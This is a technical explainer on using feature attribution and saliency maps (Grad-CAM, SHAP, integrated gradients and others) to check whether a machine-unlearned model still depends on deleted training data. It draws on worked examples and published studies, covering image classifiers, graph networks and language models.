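# Using feature attribution and saliency maps to check whether a model still depends on deleted training data

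## Deleted data, unlearning and feature attribution

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Whoever makes or orders the change then needs evidence that it worked. One source is feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. An auditor compares the scores from before and after unlearning.

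*Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI* (Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues, 2024) considers a neural network trained on thermal images from a real harbour to count the people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in each frame. In its scenario, a regulator objects to the counting of people, so the operator has to remove that class and keep the other three. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Regulators can also order deletion on their own initiative, which Velli (2024) notes may be technically complex for a model that has learned from the data. The possible orders range from erasing part of a dataset to erasing the model itself, according to *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024).

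### The original, retrained and unlearned models

The data to delete form the forget set, and the rest of the training data form the retained set. The original model is the model before deletion, trained on both. To be certain that the forget set has no influence, an operator can discard the original model and train a new one from scratch on the retained set alone. This retrained model is the reference for a successful deletion. In *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), retraining a small image classifier after deleting a random tenth of its training images took 43 minutes, while nine faster methods took between eight seconds and just over three minutes. Retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive, and sometimes the operator no longer has access to the original data.

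The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides the faster methods into exact and approximate unlearning. Exact methods still retrain, but they organize training in advance so that a deletion affects only part of it. The best-known scheme, SISA, splits the data into separate shards, trains one sub-model on each and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the sub-model whose shard held it, which takes about a tenth of the work if there are ten equal shards.

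Approximate unlearning adjusts the original model's parameters to produce the unlearned model. The operator might train the model further on the retained set, train it on the forget set with random labels, or use gradient ascent to increase its error on the forget set. None of these procedures guarantees that the influence of the deleted data is gone, so approximate unlearning needs a separate check.

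The check needs a definition of successful unlearning. We write A for the training procedure, D for the full training set, D_f for the forget set and D_r for the retained set. The original model is then A(D), the retrained model is A(D_r), and an unlearning procedure U produces the unlearned model U(A(D), D_f, D_r). Because the initial parameters and the order of the data are usually random, A(D_r) is a distribution of models. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) therefore defines the ideal as matching that distribution. An unlearned model meets this goal if nobody could tell whether it came from unlearning or from retraining.

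Certified removal limits how much the results of unlearning can differ from those of retraining without the deleted data. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning yields a model in the set must be within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining does. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, and at ε = 0.1 they can differ by about 10%. But the guarantees typically hold only for certain convex losses, as Pujol Vidal and colleagues point out, and deep networks fall outside that class.

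An unlearned model can be indistinguishable from a retrained model and still perform well on the deleted data. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the retrained classifier correctly labelled 94.8% of the deleted images, compared with 94.3% of ordinary test images. It had never trained on the deleted images, but the retained set contained many similar ones. An unlearned model that got every deleted image wrong would have differed greatly from the retrained model, and its errors would have made the deleted images stand out.

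### What accuracy and membership inference leave open

Most evaluations of unlearning measure accuracy on the forget set or use membership inference, according to *Suppression or Deletion* (2026). Membership inference means guessing whether a given record was in a model's training data from the model's behaviour, typically from how confident its outputs are.

A model can match a retrained model's accuracy on deleted data and still retain what it learned from that data. In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) removed one celebrity from a network that recognised ten. Further training on the other nine cut accuracy on the removed person's training images from 98.57% to zero, the same as the retrained model's, but a membership attack on the network still succeeded at a fairly high rate.

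Membership inference catches some of these cases. However, it gives a yes-or-no result, so it is poorly suited to detecting partial deletion, and its strongest versions can take more compute than the retraining they are meant to avoid, as *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) argues. It can also fail when the retained data resemble the deleted data.

For the harbour counter, the operator keeps every image and changes only the labels. Each label is originally the total number of people, bicycles, vehicles and motorcycles, and the deletion removes people from that total. Pujol Vidal and colleagues train their reference model from scratch on the same images with the reduced labels, which stretches the usual meaning of "retrained". Because every image remains in the training set, a membership test on the images can't detect the deletion. The counting error is also of limited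 help. Bicycles in this footage often have riders, so a counter could report the right number of bicycles while using the rider's outline as evidence for the bicycle. To detect this, an auditor has to know which part of the image the count depends on.

### Feature attribution

Suppose a model has two input features and computes f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂. For the input (1, 2), the output is 5. The first feature contributes 3 × 1 = 3, or 60% of the output, and the second contributes 1 × 2 = 2, or 40%. These numbers are feature attributions, which give each feature a score for one output of one model on one input.

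The weights alone would give a different split, 75% to 25%. They measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each feature, whereas the contributions divide up the output the model produced. Both are legitimate quantities, and attribution methods differ partly in which one they approximate. The contributions add up to the output, a property called completeness that *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists among the field's axioms.

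A neural network has no single weight per input feature. The nearest equivalent is the gradient at a given input, which is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature gives a score for each feature, and on the linear model above this recovers 3 and 2 exactly. On a curved function, the scores need not add up to the output. No single way of dividing the output among the features is obviously right because, as Wang and colleagues observe, there are as many unknown scores as features and only one prediction to constrain them. Two sound methods can therefore produce different attributions for the same model and image.

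The features of an image are its pixels, and colouring each pixel by its attribution score produces a saliency map, or heatmap. An auditor can reduce the map to a number by calculating a region's attribution share, which is the fraction of the total attribution that falls inside it. For the harbour counter, the natural region is the set of boxes around people.

The toy model can illustrate this check on the counter. Suppose x₁ measures people and x₂ measures vehicles, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The original model has weights 3 and 1, so people account for 60% of the attribution. Suppose retraining without people in the labels gives weights 0 and 1, and a fast unlearning method gives 0.5 and 1. The unlearned model's contributions are then 0.5 and 2, so people still account for 20% of its attribution, compared with 0% in the retrained model. Residual dependence is this excess over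 retrained models. If the retrained model had also put 20% on people, perhaps because riders help to reveal bicycles, the unlearned model's 20% would not count as residual dependence.

Pujol Vidal and colleagues explicitly proposed this check in November 2024 and described their work as the first to use explanation methods to verify unlearning. They scored the heatmaps of four unlearned counting models against those of a retrained model. The unlearned models placed more attribution on people than the retrained model did.

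Heatmaps had appeared in unlearning papers before that, as illustrations. The closest precedent is *VeriFi* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022), a study of federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model without pooling their data. One participant's images carried a small white square that taught the model to answer "airplane". Before unlearning, the model's heatmap for a picture of a dog with the square added was brightest on the square. After retraining without that participant, the bright spot vanished, while after weaker unlearning methods it only dimmed. This comparison uses the same logic as the check, but *VeriFi* showed it on only one image and did not score it.

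Chen and colleagues published maps in which the emphasis moved from a removed celebrity's face to the background, and concluded that the model's output held almost no information about the deleted data. Such maps cannot support that conclusion, because they show what an output responds to but do not measure how much information it carries. *Deep Unlearning* (2023) also used heatmaps to show that a classifier no longer highlighted cat features.

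Few later papers have used the explicit version. *Forget and Explain* (2025) applied it to graph neural networks, which make predictions about the nodes of a network, and compared the maps using five metrics. Papers still commonly use maps as illustrations. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, bases its visual analysis on three images.

### Training-data attribution and weight saliency

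In the unlearning literature, "attribution" and "saliency" each have a second meaning that can be confused with the input attribution described so far.

Training-data attribution scores training records to estimate which ones shaped a model or one of its outputs. A standard tool is the influence function, which doesn't produce a heatmap over an input. Xu and colleagues define it as the change in the model's parameters when one record z gets slightly more weight in training. To a first approximation, that change is −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) per unit of weight, where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the model's error on the record and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Deleting one of n records lowers its weight by 1/n, so the parameters should shift by about H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/n.

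Weight saliency scores a model's parameters and is used to produce an unlearned model. Fan and colleagues built SalUn, short for "saliency unlearning", on it. They compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set with respect to every parameter of the original model, then edit only the parameters whose gradient has an absolute value at or above a threshold. They recommend setting the threshold at the median, which leaves half of the parameters frozen.

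SalUn's name is not evidence that the deletion worked. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compares SalUn's selection of weights with a random selection of the same size and with no selection. All three reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the class could still be recovered from the network's internal activations in each case.

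### Feature dependence and record influence

A model has a feature dependence when changing a given part or property of the input changes its output. A training record has influence when training without it would have produced a different model. Attribution maps give evidence about dependence, whereas unlearning, as defined above, concerns influence. *CAFÉ* (2025), which develops tests for feature unlearning, draws a related distinction. It describes attribution methods as measuring predictive dependence and warns that a feature's influence can survive in other variables after the feature is removed from the inputs. For example, a credit model with no income column may still carry the influence of income through the applicant's postcode.

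A model can still depend on a feature after the influence of the deleted data is gone. If one woman withdraws her photographs from a face detector's training set, which also includes a million other people, a detector retrained without them will still respond to her face, and its heatmap will still be bright there, because it learned what faces look like from the remaining photographs.

Deleted records can also keep influencing a model's predictions without visibly changing how it depends on its features. Suppose the records raised every prediction by half a unit, so that the original model is 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and the retrained model is 3x₁ + x₂. At the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, multiplying gradient by input gives attributions of 3 and 2 for both models. An operator who left the original model unchanged would therefore pass a comparison of maps, even though every prediction would still be 0.5 higher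 because of the deleted records.

Deleting data can create a dependence that the original model lacked. Dolgova and colleagues prove this with a constructed dataset. Each input has a shortcut feature that predicts the label throughout the data, and a pair of numbers whose product predicts the label in the retained set and its opposite in the forget set. If the forget set makes up a fraction ε of the data, they scale the pairs so that the retained set contributes (1 − ε) × ε to the overall signal and the forget set contributes −ε × (1 − ε). These contributions cancel, so a model trained on all the data relies only on the shortcut. Removing the forget set, however small, ends the cancellation, so the retrained model relies on the product and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. An auditor who looked only for fading attributions would miss the new reliance on the product.

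Comparing maps therefore provides evidence about deleted records only if those records caused the dependence, so that models retrained without them do not show it. The white square in Gao and colleagues' experiment met this condition by design, because only the departing participant's images contained it.

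## Deciding what trace the deleted data could leave in a heatmap

Most deletion requests don't come with a marker as convenient as the white square that Gao and colleagues used. Before computing any map, an auditor therefore has to predict which region or feature the original model uses because of the deleted data, and how much attribution that region or feature would receive in a retrained model. Choosing the region in advance stops the auditor from searching a map for any area where attribution happens to have dropped.

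The prediction depends on what the request covers. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, distinguish class requests, which cover every example of a class or of a person, from sample requests, which cover designated examples. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, consider requests that target part of the data in many examples, such as a celebrity's leaked home address repeated in thousands of posts. Deleting every such post would remove far more than the address, so they correct the address and keep the rest of each post. They treat labels the same way, and the order to stop counting people in the harbour is this type of request.

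| What the request covers | Where to look | What retrained models should show there |
|---|---|---|
| An object class | The pixels of that object | Only as much attribution as the retained classes justify |
| An input feature | The feature itself and any features correlated with it | Little on the feature, possibly more on its substitutes |
| A planted marker | The marker's pixels | About what any meaningless patch of that size attracts |
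| Graph nodes | The neighbours of the deleted nodes | A changed pattern, which only retraining can supply |
| Individual records | The records themselves and close lookalikes | Often almost the same map as before |
| A fact in a language model | The words naming the subject, when the model states the fact | No more preference for the fact than a good guess would give |

### Object classes and input features

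For the harbour counter, a lone pedestrian on the quay is a clearer test image than a cyclist. Even a retrained model may use riders to find bicycles, but a lone pedestrian's outline would help little in finding any of the three retained classes.

Predicting the trace is harder when a classifier loses all its images of one class. If an operator deletes the cats and keeps the dogs, a retrained model still has to label a photograph of a cat, and it may well answer "dog" because of the fur and ears. Its map for "dog" would be bright on the cat, so the auditor can't require the map to be dark on the animal.

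Some regions of the heatmap may even have to get brighter. Dolgova and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups. They compared 20 networks trained on the full set with 20 retrained after one class was deleted from each group, a fifth of the training data. Some of the original networks' internal features disappeared on retraining and new ones emerged, and the two changes were about equal in size. These features are patterns of activation inside the network, so an auditor can't use the result to decide which pixels to watch.

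Dolgova and colleagues constructed a dataset on which retraining replaces a shortcut with a new feature, the product of two numbers, and showed that an unlearning method can miss this feature. They prove that unlearning by training on random labels leaves the shortcut (1 − ε)/2ε times as strong as the product in the model's internal representation, where ε is the deleted fraction of the data. When 1% of the data is deleted, the shortcut is still 49.5 times as strong as the product, whereas under retraining the ratio falls towards zero.

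When the deleted data is an input feature, the expected trace depends on whether the feature stays among the model's inputs. Warnecke and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring system in which race or gender must be replaced with neutral content. If the operator drops the column instead, its attribution is zero in every later model, however poor the unlearning, so the zero is not evidence that unlearning worked. Columns correlated with the dropped one are more informative. For example, retraining without income can raise the attribution of an applicant's postcode, because the model now uses the postcode as a proxy for income. Cutting the income column out of the original model without retraining would then leave the postcode's attribution too low.

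If the column stays but holds zero for every training record, a retrained neural network may still respond to it. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights on a column of zeros keep their random starting values unless the training procedure shrinks all weights. When the auditor feeds in real values, the column can therefore receive some attribution, with a size and sign that vary between training runs.

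### A planted marker

The white square avoids most of these difficulties. A model retrained without the departing participant should not associate the square with airplanes, and the auditor knows the square's exact position. The participant also labelled the marked images "airplane" regardless of what they showed, so the square and the rest of the picture point to different labels, which makes it easy to see which of the two the model is using.

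Gao and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They split the data among 100 participants, ten of whom contributed to each round of training. One participant added a 5 × 5 pixel square, covering 2.4% of the image, to some of its pictures and trained on them in round 110. The server began unlearning in round 120, and training continued to round 200. They then applied Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the activations of one layer, to the picture of a dog with the square added. They did this for seven unlearning methods and for a server that did nothing when the participant left, and described the results in words.

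| Method | What the server does | Attention on the square at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Starts again without the participant | Gone |
| Retraining from a checkpoint | Starts again from a stored earlier model | Clearly weaker |
| Differential privacy | Adds noise to the participant's update | Clearly weaker |
| Scale-to-unlearn | Shrinks the participant's update to a tenth | Clearly weaker |
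| Calibrated gradient subtraction | Subtracts past updates, estimated with the help of other participants' histories | Slightly weaker |
| Generated gradient subtraction | Subtracts updates that a trained generator produces | Slightly weaker |
| Individual gradient subtraction | Subtracts the participant's own updates | Slightly weaker |
| No unlearning | Continues training without the participant | Slightly weaker |

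In the last row, attention on the square faded a little even though the server did not attempt unlearning, because further training on other participants' images gradually overwrote the association. The trigger also became less effective. Before unlearning, the square made the model answer "airplane" on 84.8% of marked images. By the end of training, this had fallen to 30.4% with no unlearning and to between 30.2% and 30.4% with the three subtraction methods. On this dataset, the subtraction methods weakened the trigger about as much as ordinary training did. Fading attention on the square is therefore evidence of unlearning only if it fades more than in a model that kept training without unlearning.

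The original model must also have learned a marker before the marker's absence from the unlearned model can count as evidence of deletion. On the four datasets with larger images, the trigger worked no better than random guessing. On CIFAR-10, when the server combined updates by rules that discount outliers, the trigger's success rate was below 10% even before unlearning. An auditor who skipped the original model's map would see a dark square in the unlearned model's map and wrongly attribute it to the deletion. Zhou and colleagues also point out that someone has to insert markers before training, which ordinary model services rarely allow, and Gao and colleagues warn that a trigger in a shared model is a security hole for every participant.

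Even if a model learns a marker and later forgets it, that is weak evidence that it has forgotten the unmarked data. A model can lose an artificial rule linking a white square to airplanes while keeping everything it learned from the participant's ordinary photographs. In a run without markers, Gao and colleagues found that the final model correctly classified 85% of a departed participant's images when the server did nothing, compared with 87% when the participant stayed. Ordinary training that removed most of the trigger's effect therefore barely changed performance on ordinary images. Gao and colleagues also tracked five types of marker through retraining. For four of them, performance on the markers rose and fell with performance on the participant's data. The exception was the trigger, the only one of the five that leaves a visible region in a heatmap.

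### Graph nodes

A graph neural network computes its prediction for each node from that node's features and those of its neighbours. In *Forget and Explain*, the operator deletes a random 5% of the nodes. Retraining and some of the faster methods remove these nodes from the graph, so their attribution share is zero by construction, whatever the model's weights still contain. After these methods, a heatmap can't show a trace on the deleted nodes themselves, which are the obvious place to look.

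In the map from before the deletion, these nodes also held about as much of the total attribution as any random 5% of nodes would, between 4.2% and 5.6% across five datasets and two types of network.

*Forget and Explain* examines the region within two steps of each deleted node for traces of that node. The networks in the study have two layers, and each layer passes information one step along the graph, so a node directly affects predictions up to two steps away.

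That region can change without any unlearning, because removing a node alters the input graph, which can shift the attributions of the node's neighbours even if the model's weights stay the same. An auditor can separate this effect from that of unlearning by running the original, unlearned and retrained models on the same reduced graph. Any remaining difference between their maps then comes from the weights.

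### Individual records

Requests from individuals usually concern single records, and these are the hardest to connect with a heatmap. A model with one feature and one weight shows why. Fit y = wx by least squares to the three records (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The best weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

w = (2 + 8 + 27) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 37/14 ≈ 2.64

Without the third record, the feature's coefficient is (2 + 8) / (1 + 4) = 2. At x = 2, the feature's attribution is 5.29 before the deletion and 4 after it. Its attribution share is 100% both times because the model has no other feature, so a heatmap that displays only shares would look identical for the two models.

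The absolute attribution does change, but you can't tell from 5.29 alone that a third of the data should not be there. Suppose a fast unlearning method produces w = 2.3, so the attribution is 4.6. This is closer to the retrained model's value of 4, but without that value for comparison, you couldn't tell that an excess of 0.6 remains.

If the third record had been (3, 6), the weight would have been 28/14 = 2 with it and 2 without it. Because the record fits the same line as the others, the original and retrained models are identical, and comparing their maps could not show whether the operator had done anything. A record can leave a trace only if it moves the model away from what the other data support.

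An auditor can use the influence function to estimate this pull before retraining. For the record (3, 9), the first-order formula predicts that deletion will lower the weight by 0.23, to 2.41, while the true drop is 0.64. The estimate has the right sign but is much too small, because the formula is accurate only when each record has little effect on the total, and this record is one of only three. The approximation is usually better with thousands of records, though it can still fail for deep networks.

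*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* roughly indicates how many records leave a trace in a real image classifier. The experiment trains a network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, then deletes 5,000 of them at random. The original model classified all 5,000 correctly. The model retrained without them still classified 86.32% of them correctly, about the same as its 85.91% accuracy on ordinary test images.

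That leaves 684 deleted images for which the retrained model predicted a different class, and these are the natural place to look for changed maps. For example, the original model classified one photograph of a bird correctly with a confidence of 0.999, while the retrained model classified it as a cat at 0.777 and the unlearned model did the same at 0.901. However, not all 684 changes are due to the particular images deleted. The retrained model had an eighth less data and made 35 passes through it instead of 50, and its accuracy on test images was four points lower than the original's.

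For the other deleted images, a retrained model can legitimately depend on the same features, just as the face detector still responds to a woman who withdrew her photographs. The study measured how similar two images are to the model by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the lists of 512 numbers that the network uses to represent them. A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. One deleted photograph of a ship had a similarity of 0.998 to a retained photograph, also of a ship. A model that trains on the retained photograph can use the same kind of hull to classify the deleted one, so the auditor should expect the heatmap to highlight the hull after a successful deletion.

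The ship example also shows how unlearning can go too far. Before unlearning, the Grad-CAM map of the deleted photograph covered the hull and the structure around it. Afterwards the map was sparse, and the model was less confident than even the retrained model, so it had lost confidence that the retained data justified. An auditor who expected the map to stop highlighting the ship would mistake this for success.

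The figure of 0.998 may overstate how alike the two photographs are, because the study computed it with the original model. That model had trained on both photographs under the label "ship", and such training tends to give images with the same label similar embeddings. A model retrained without the deleted photograph would give a fairer measure.

### Facts in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one token at a time. A heatmap for text scores each prompt token by how much it contributed to a token of the answer. If the request is to remove a fact, such as where an author was born, the auditor has to choose the answer tokens that carry the fact and the prompt tokens that should no longer lead to them.

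Two papers from 2026 deal with the first choice. In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) argue that names, dates and specific facts carry the knowledge, while other tokens serve grammar and structure. Their method, TokenUnlearn, finds the important tokens by hiding all the nouns in the question and measuring how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. If hiding an author's name cuts the probability of the birthplace from 0.9 to 0.1, the birthplace scores ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. A word like "in", whose probability drops from 0.95 to 0.90, scores only 0.05. TokenUnlearn combines this score with a measure of the model's uncertainty at each token, weighting them 70 to 30, and by default applies the unlearning update only to the highest-scoring 20% of tokens.

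Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, arrive at a similar list: names, dates, quantities, rare identifiers and phrases that state an attribute. They treat a token as specific to the deleted text if the model can stop producing it there without getting worse on the retained text. Function words and punctuation fail this test. Their method, ATWU, trains a small scorer on the model's internal activations to make this distinction during unlearning.

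Yüce and colleagues compared the scores with reference labels marking the words that carry each fact. Given one fact-bearing token and one structural token from the same text, ATWU scored the fact-bearing one higher about 75% of the time on average. Favouring nouns achieved 67% to 68%, and guessing would achieve 50%. ATWU's accuracy may be good enough to guide an update, but an auditor who let such a scorer choose the tokens would often examine the wrong ones. For a single request, marking the tokens by hand is safer.

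Both papers use attribution scores to decide where to apply the unlearning update, but verify the result with other measures. Yüce and colleagues have a separate language model grade the answers to paraphrased questions. Their experiments show that finding the right tokens does not ensure removal. Using the reference labels, a small model scored 39.5 out of 100 for forgetting, after subtracting the damage to retained knowledge, with plain gradient ascent, and 86.2 with a loss that eases off once a token has become unlikely. Wu and Zhou warn that traces may persist after TokenUnlearn and that an attacker might recover them by further training or clever prompting.

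An auditor could still use the masking score for verification by comparing how strongly the birthplace depends on the author's name in the unlearned and retrained models. Both papers test their methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Invented authors work much like planted markers, because no other text could have taught the model about them. The retrained model's answer may still depend on the name, because a Hungarian-sounding name makes Budapest a better guess than Lima. For a real public figure, other documents in the retained set may state the same birthplace, so a retrained model could legitimately produce it.

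The comparison is weak evidence if the operator used the same score to choose which tokens to suppress. A low score on those tokens could just mean that the model no longer gives the original wording. The auditor should therefore include paraphrases of both the questions and the answers.

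## Choosing the attribution method and the output to explain

Once the auditor knows which region to watch, they must choose a method to score it and a model output for the scores to explain. Different methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order. The choice of output matters most after an operator deletes a whole class, because the same unlearned model can then produce a bright or a blank map, depending on the output explained.

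### Seven attribution methods

A small model shows how the methods differ. Let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of a pedestrian's head and legs that are visible. The model's "person" score is f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), so either part gives the full score if it is entirely visible. In the test frame both are entirely visible, so the output is 1.

The plain gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is zero for both parts, because hiding a little of the head still leaves the sum above 1. The output has levelled off, which is known as saturation. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, since the product is also zero.

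Integrated gradients gets around saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path. The path runs from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any features, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

From the baseline (0, 0), the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the head and legs each get a score of 0.5. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is 1 here. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps.

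Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records the drop in the output, f(x) − f(x without part i). For an image, the part is usually a square patch that slides across the picture. In the example, covering only the head or only the legs gives a drop of zero, because the part still visible is enough to keep the output the same.

SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It averages what a feature adds over every order in which the features could arrive:

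φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, S ranges over all sets of features that exclude i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The head adds 1 to the output if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, 0.5. There are 2^d possible sets, so most versions sample them.

LIME hides random combinations of parts, runs the model on each masked copy and fits a linear model to the results. It chooses the coefficients c to minimise

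Σ_m π(m) × [f(m) − c₀ − Σᵢ cᵢmᵢ]²

where mᵢ is 1 if part i is visible in copy m and 0 if not, and the weight π(m) is larger for copies closer to the original. With equal weights on the four possible copies, the head and the legs again get 0.5 each.

Grad-CAM and SIDU use an inner layer of a convolutional network. Each channel k produces a coarse grid of activations, A_k. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the gradient of the output f with respect to A_k, averaged over the grid, ω_k = mean(∂f/∂A_k). The map is ReLU(Σ_k ω_k A_k), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

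SIDU, short for "similarity difference and uniqueness", needs no gradients. It turns each channel into a mask, multiplies the image by the mask and runs the model again. If P is the vector of outputs for the full image and P_k the vector for the k-th masked copy, the weight of mask k is

exp(−‖P − P_k‖ / 2σ²) × Σ_j ‖P_k − P_j‖

with σ a constant. A mask counts for more if it preserves the original prediction and if its result differs from those of the other masks. The map is the weighted sum of the masks.

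| Method | Score of head, legs | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0, 0 | Gradients | Vanishes where the output has levelled off |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | Gradients | Depends on the baseline |
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | Outputs | Overlooks parts that can replace each other |
| SHAP | 0.5, 0.5 | Outputs | Many model runs, and "absent" has several meanings |
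| LIME | 0.5, 0.5 | Outputs | Changes with the random masks |
| Grad-CAM | – | Gradients and one layer's activations | Coarse, and drops evidence against the class |
| SIDU | – | Outputs and one layer's activations | Cannot single out one class |

An outside auditor who can only send inputs to the model is limited to occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

### Images, tables, graphs and text

For images, Sarpong and Commey favour Grad-CAM where a coarse location is enough and integrated gradients where individual pixels matter. The choice usually depends on the size of the watched region. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so one cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. A distant pedestrian can be smaller than that, and Grad-CAM would spread the pedestrian's attribution over the surrounding quay. Summing integrated gradients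 inside the box around the person avoids this. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, need adapted rules if the auditor uses a method that passes the output back layer by layer. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains that the usual rules don't keep the total attribution constant through the attention and normalisation layers.

For tabular data, SHAP is the usual choice, and a variant called TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees. The auditor still has to choose how to compute v(S), the model's average output when only the features in S are present. The interventional version replaces absent features with values drawn from other records, regardless of the present features' values. The conditional version averages only over values that fit the present features. Suppose a credit model uses only the applicant's postcode,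 and income tracks postcode perfectly. Interventional SHAP gives income zero, because changing it never changes the output. Conditional SHAP gives income half the attribution, because knowing the income reveals the postcode. The interventional version is the right one for checking whether the model still uses a deleted column, though it tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a high income in a poor district. Researchers disagree about the better default. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management.

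Integrated gradients and SHAP also have versions for graphs, where the auditor has to state whether "removing" a node means blanking its features, cutting its links or both.

For text, integrated gradients scores every number in a token's embedding, and the auditor adds up those scores to get one score per token. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers. An auditor checking one deleted fact can avoid that difficulty by fixing the answer in advance and explaining the log-probability the model assigns to it.

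### Class score or class probability

A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class from h, the list of activations that the rest of the network produces for an image. For the deleted class, say "cat", the score is z = w·h + b. The weights w set how much each activation counts, and the bias b is a constant that is the same for every image. A function called softmax then converts the scores to probabilities:

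p = e^z / (e^z + R)

where R is the sum of e^(score) over the other classes.

Suppose an operator "deletes" cats just by subtracting 10 from b. The model stops answering "cat", but the gradient of z is still w·∂h/∂x, because b doesn't depend on the image. The other six methods also give the same map of the scores as before. Occlusion, SHAP, SIDU and integrated gradients compare outputs of the same model, so b cancels out, and in LIME it ends up in the constant c₀. A map of z will therefore still be bright on the cat's ears, which is correct because the network still computes everything it learned about cats.

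The probability behaves differently. Its gradient is

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) × ∂(z − ln R)/∂x

The second factor measures how each pixel affects the lead of "cat" over its rivals, and it does not depend on b. The first factor shrinks towards zero as p does. For the log-probability, the first factor is 1 − p, which grows towards 1 as p shrinks. If z starts at 4 and ln R is 0, the factors are as follows.

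| Amount subtracted from b | Probability of "cat" | Factor for the score's lead | Factor for the probability | Factor for the log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.998 |

In all three rows, the network has learned the same things about cats. The probability map first gets 14 times brighter, as the class loses its large lead, and then fades to a seventh of its original strength. The log-probability map gets steadily brighter, by a factor of 55 in total. Log-probabilities are standard for language models, so an auditor of one could mistake this brightening for a growing dependence on the deleted text.

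The fading is also easy to miss or to create by accident. Because b changes only the first factor, the gradient map of p keeps exactly the same pattern. An auditor who rescales each map to its own maximum, or calculates attribution shares, would see no change. On a common colour scale, the same map would look blank.

An auditor who has only probabilities can recover z − ln R by computing the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose R = 1 and covering the cat's ears lowers z from 4 to 1. The probability falls by 0.251 and the log-odds fall by 3. After the operator subtracts 10 from b, covering the ears lowers z from −6 to −9. The log-odds still fall by 3, but the probability falls by only 0.0023, about a hundredth as much as before. The auditor can measure this drop in log-odds only if the service reports small probabilities precisely enough. After the subtraction, a service that rounds to two decimals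 would return zero whether or not the ears were covered.

An operator can also set w to zero. Then z = b for every image, so every method gives a blank map of z. But the representation h is intact, and a new last layer could recover the class from it. To detect this, the auditor must test h directly.

*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) compared seven existing ways of deleting a class. When cats were deleted from a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, several of the methods pushed the bias for "cat" strongly negative. Changing only the bias also substantially lowered accuracy on the deleted class. Another of the seven methods, logit masking, sets the class's score to minus infinity at inference and changes no weights. Across five single-class deletions, it left the network with 90.9% accuracy on the retained classes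 and 0% on the deleted one, against 90.7% and 0% after retraining, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that nothing had been removed from the network.

A negative bias alone does not mean that the deletion failed, since Hatami and colleagues' retrained network also had a strong bias shift. If the retrained network keeps an output for "cat" but never trains on an example with that label, every training step lowers the cat score and the bias with it. It is therefore more useful to compare the unlearned model's b and w with those of retrained models. If the retrained model has no "cat" output, there is no z to compare, and the auditor has to map the outputs of the retained classes instead.

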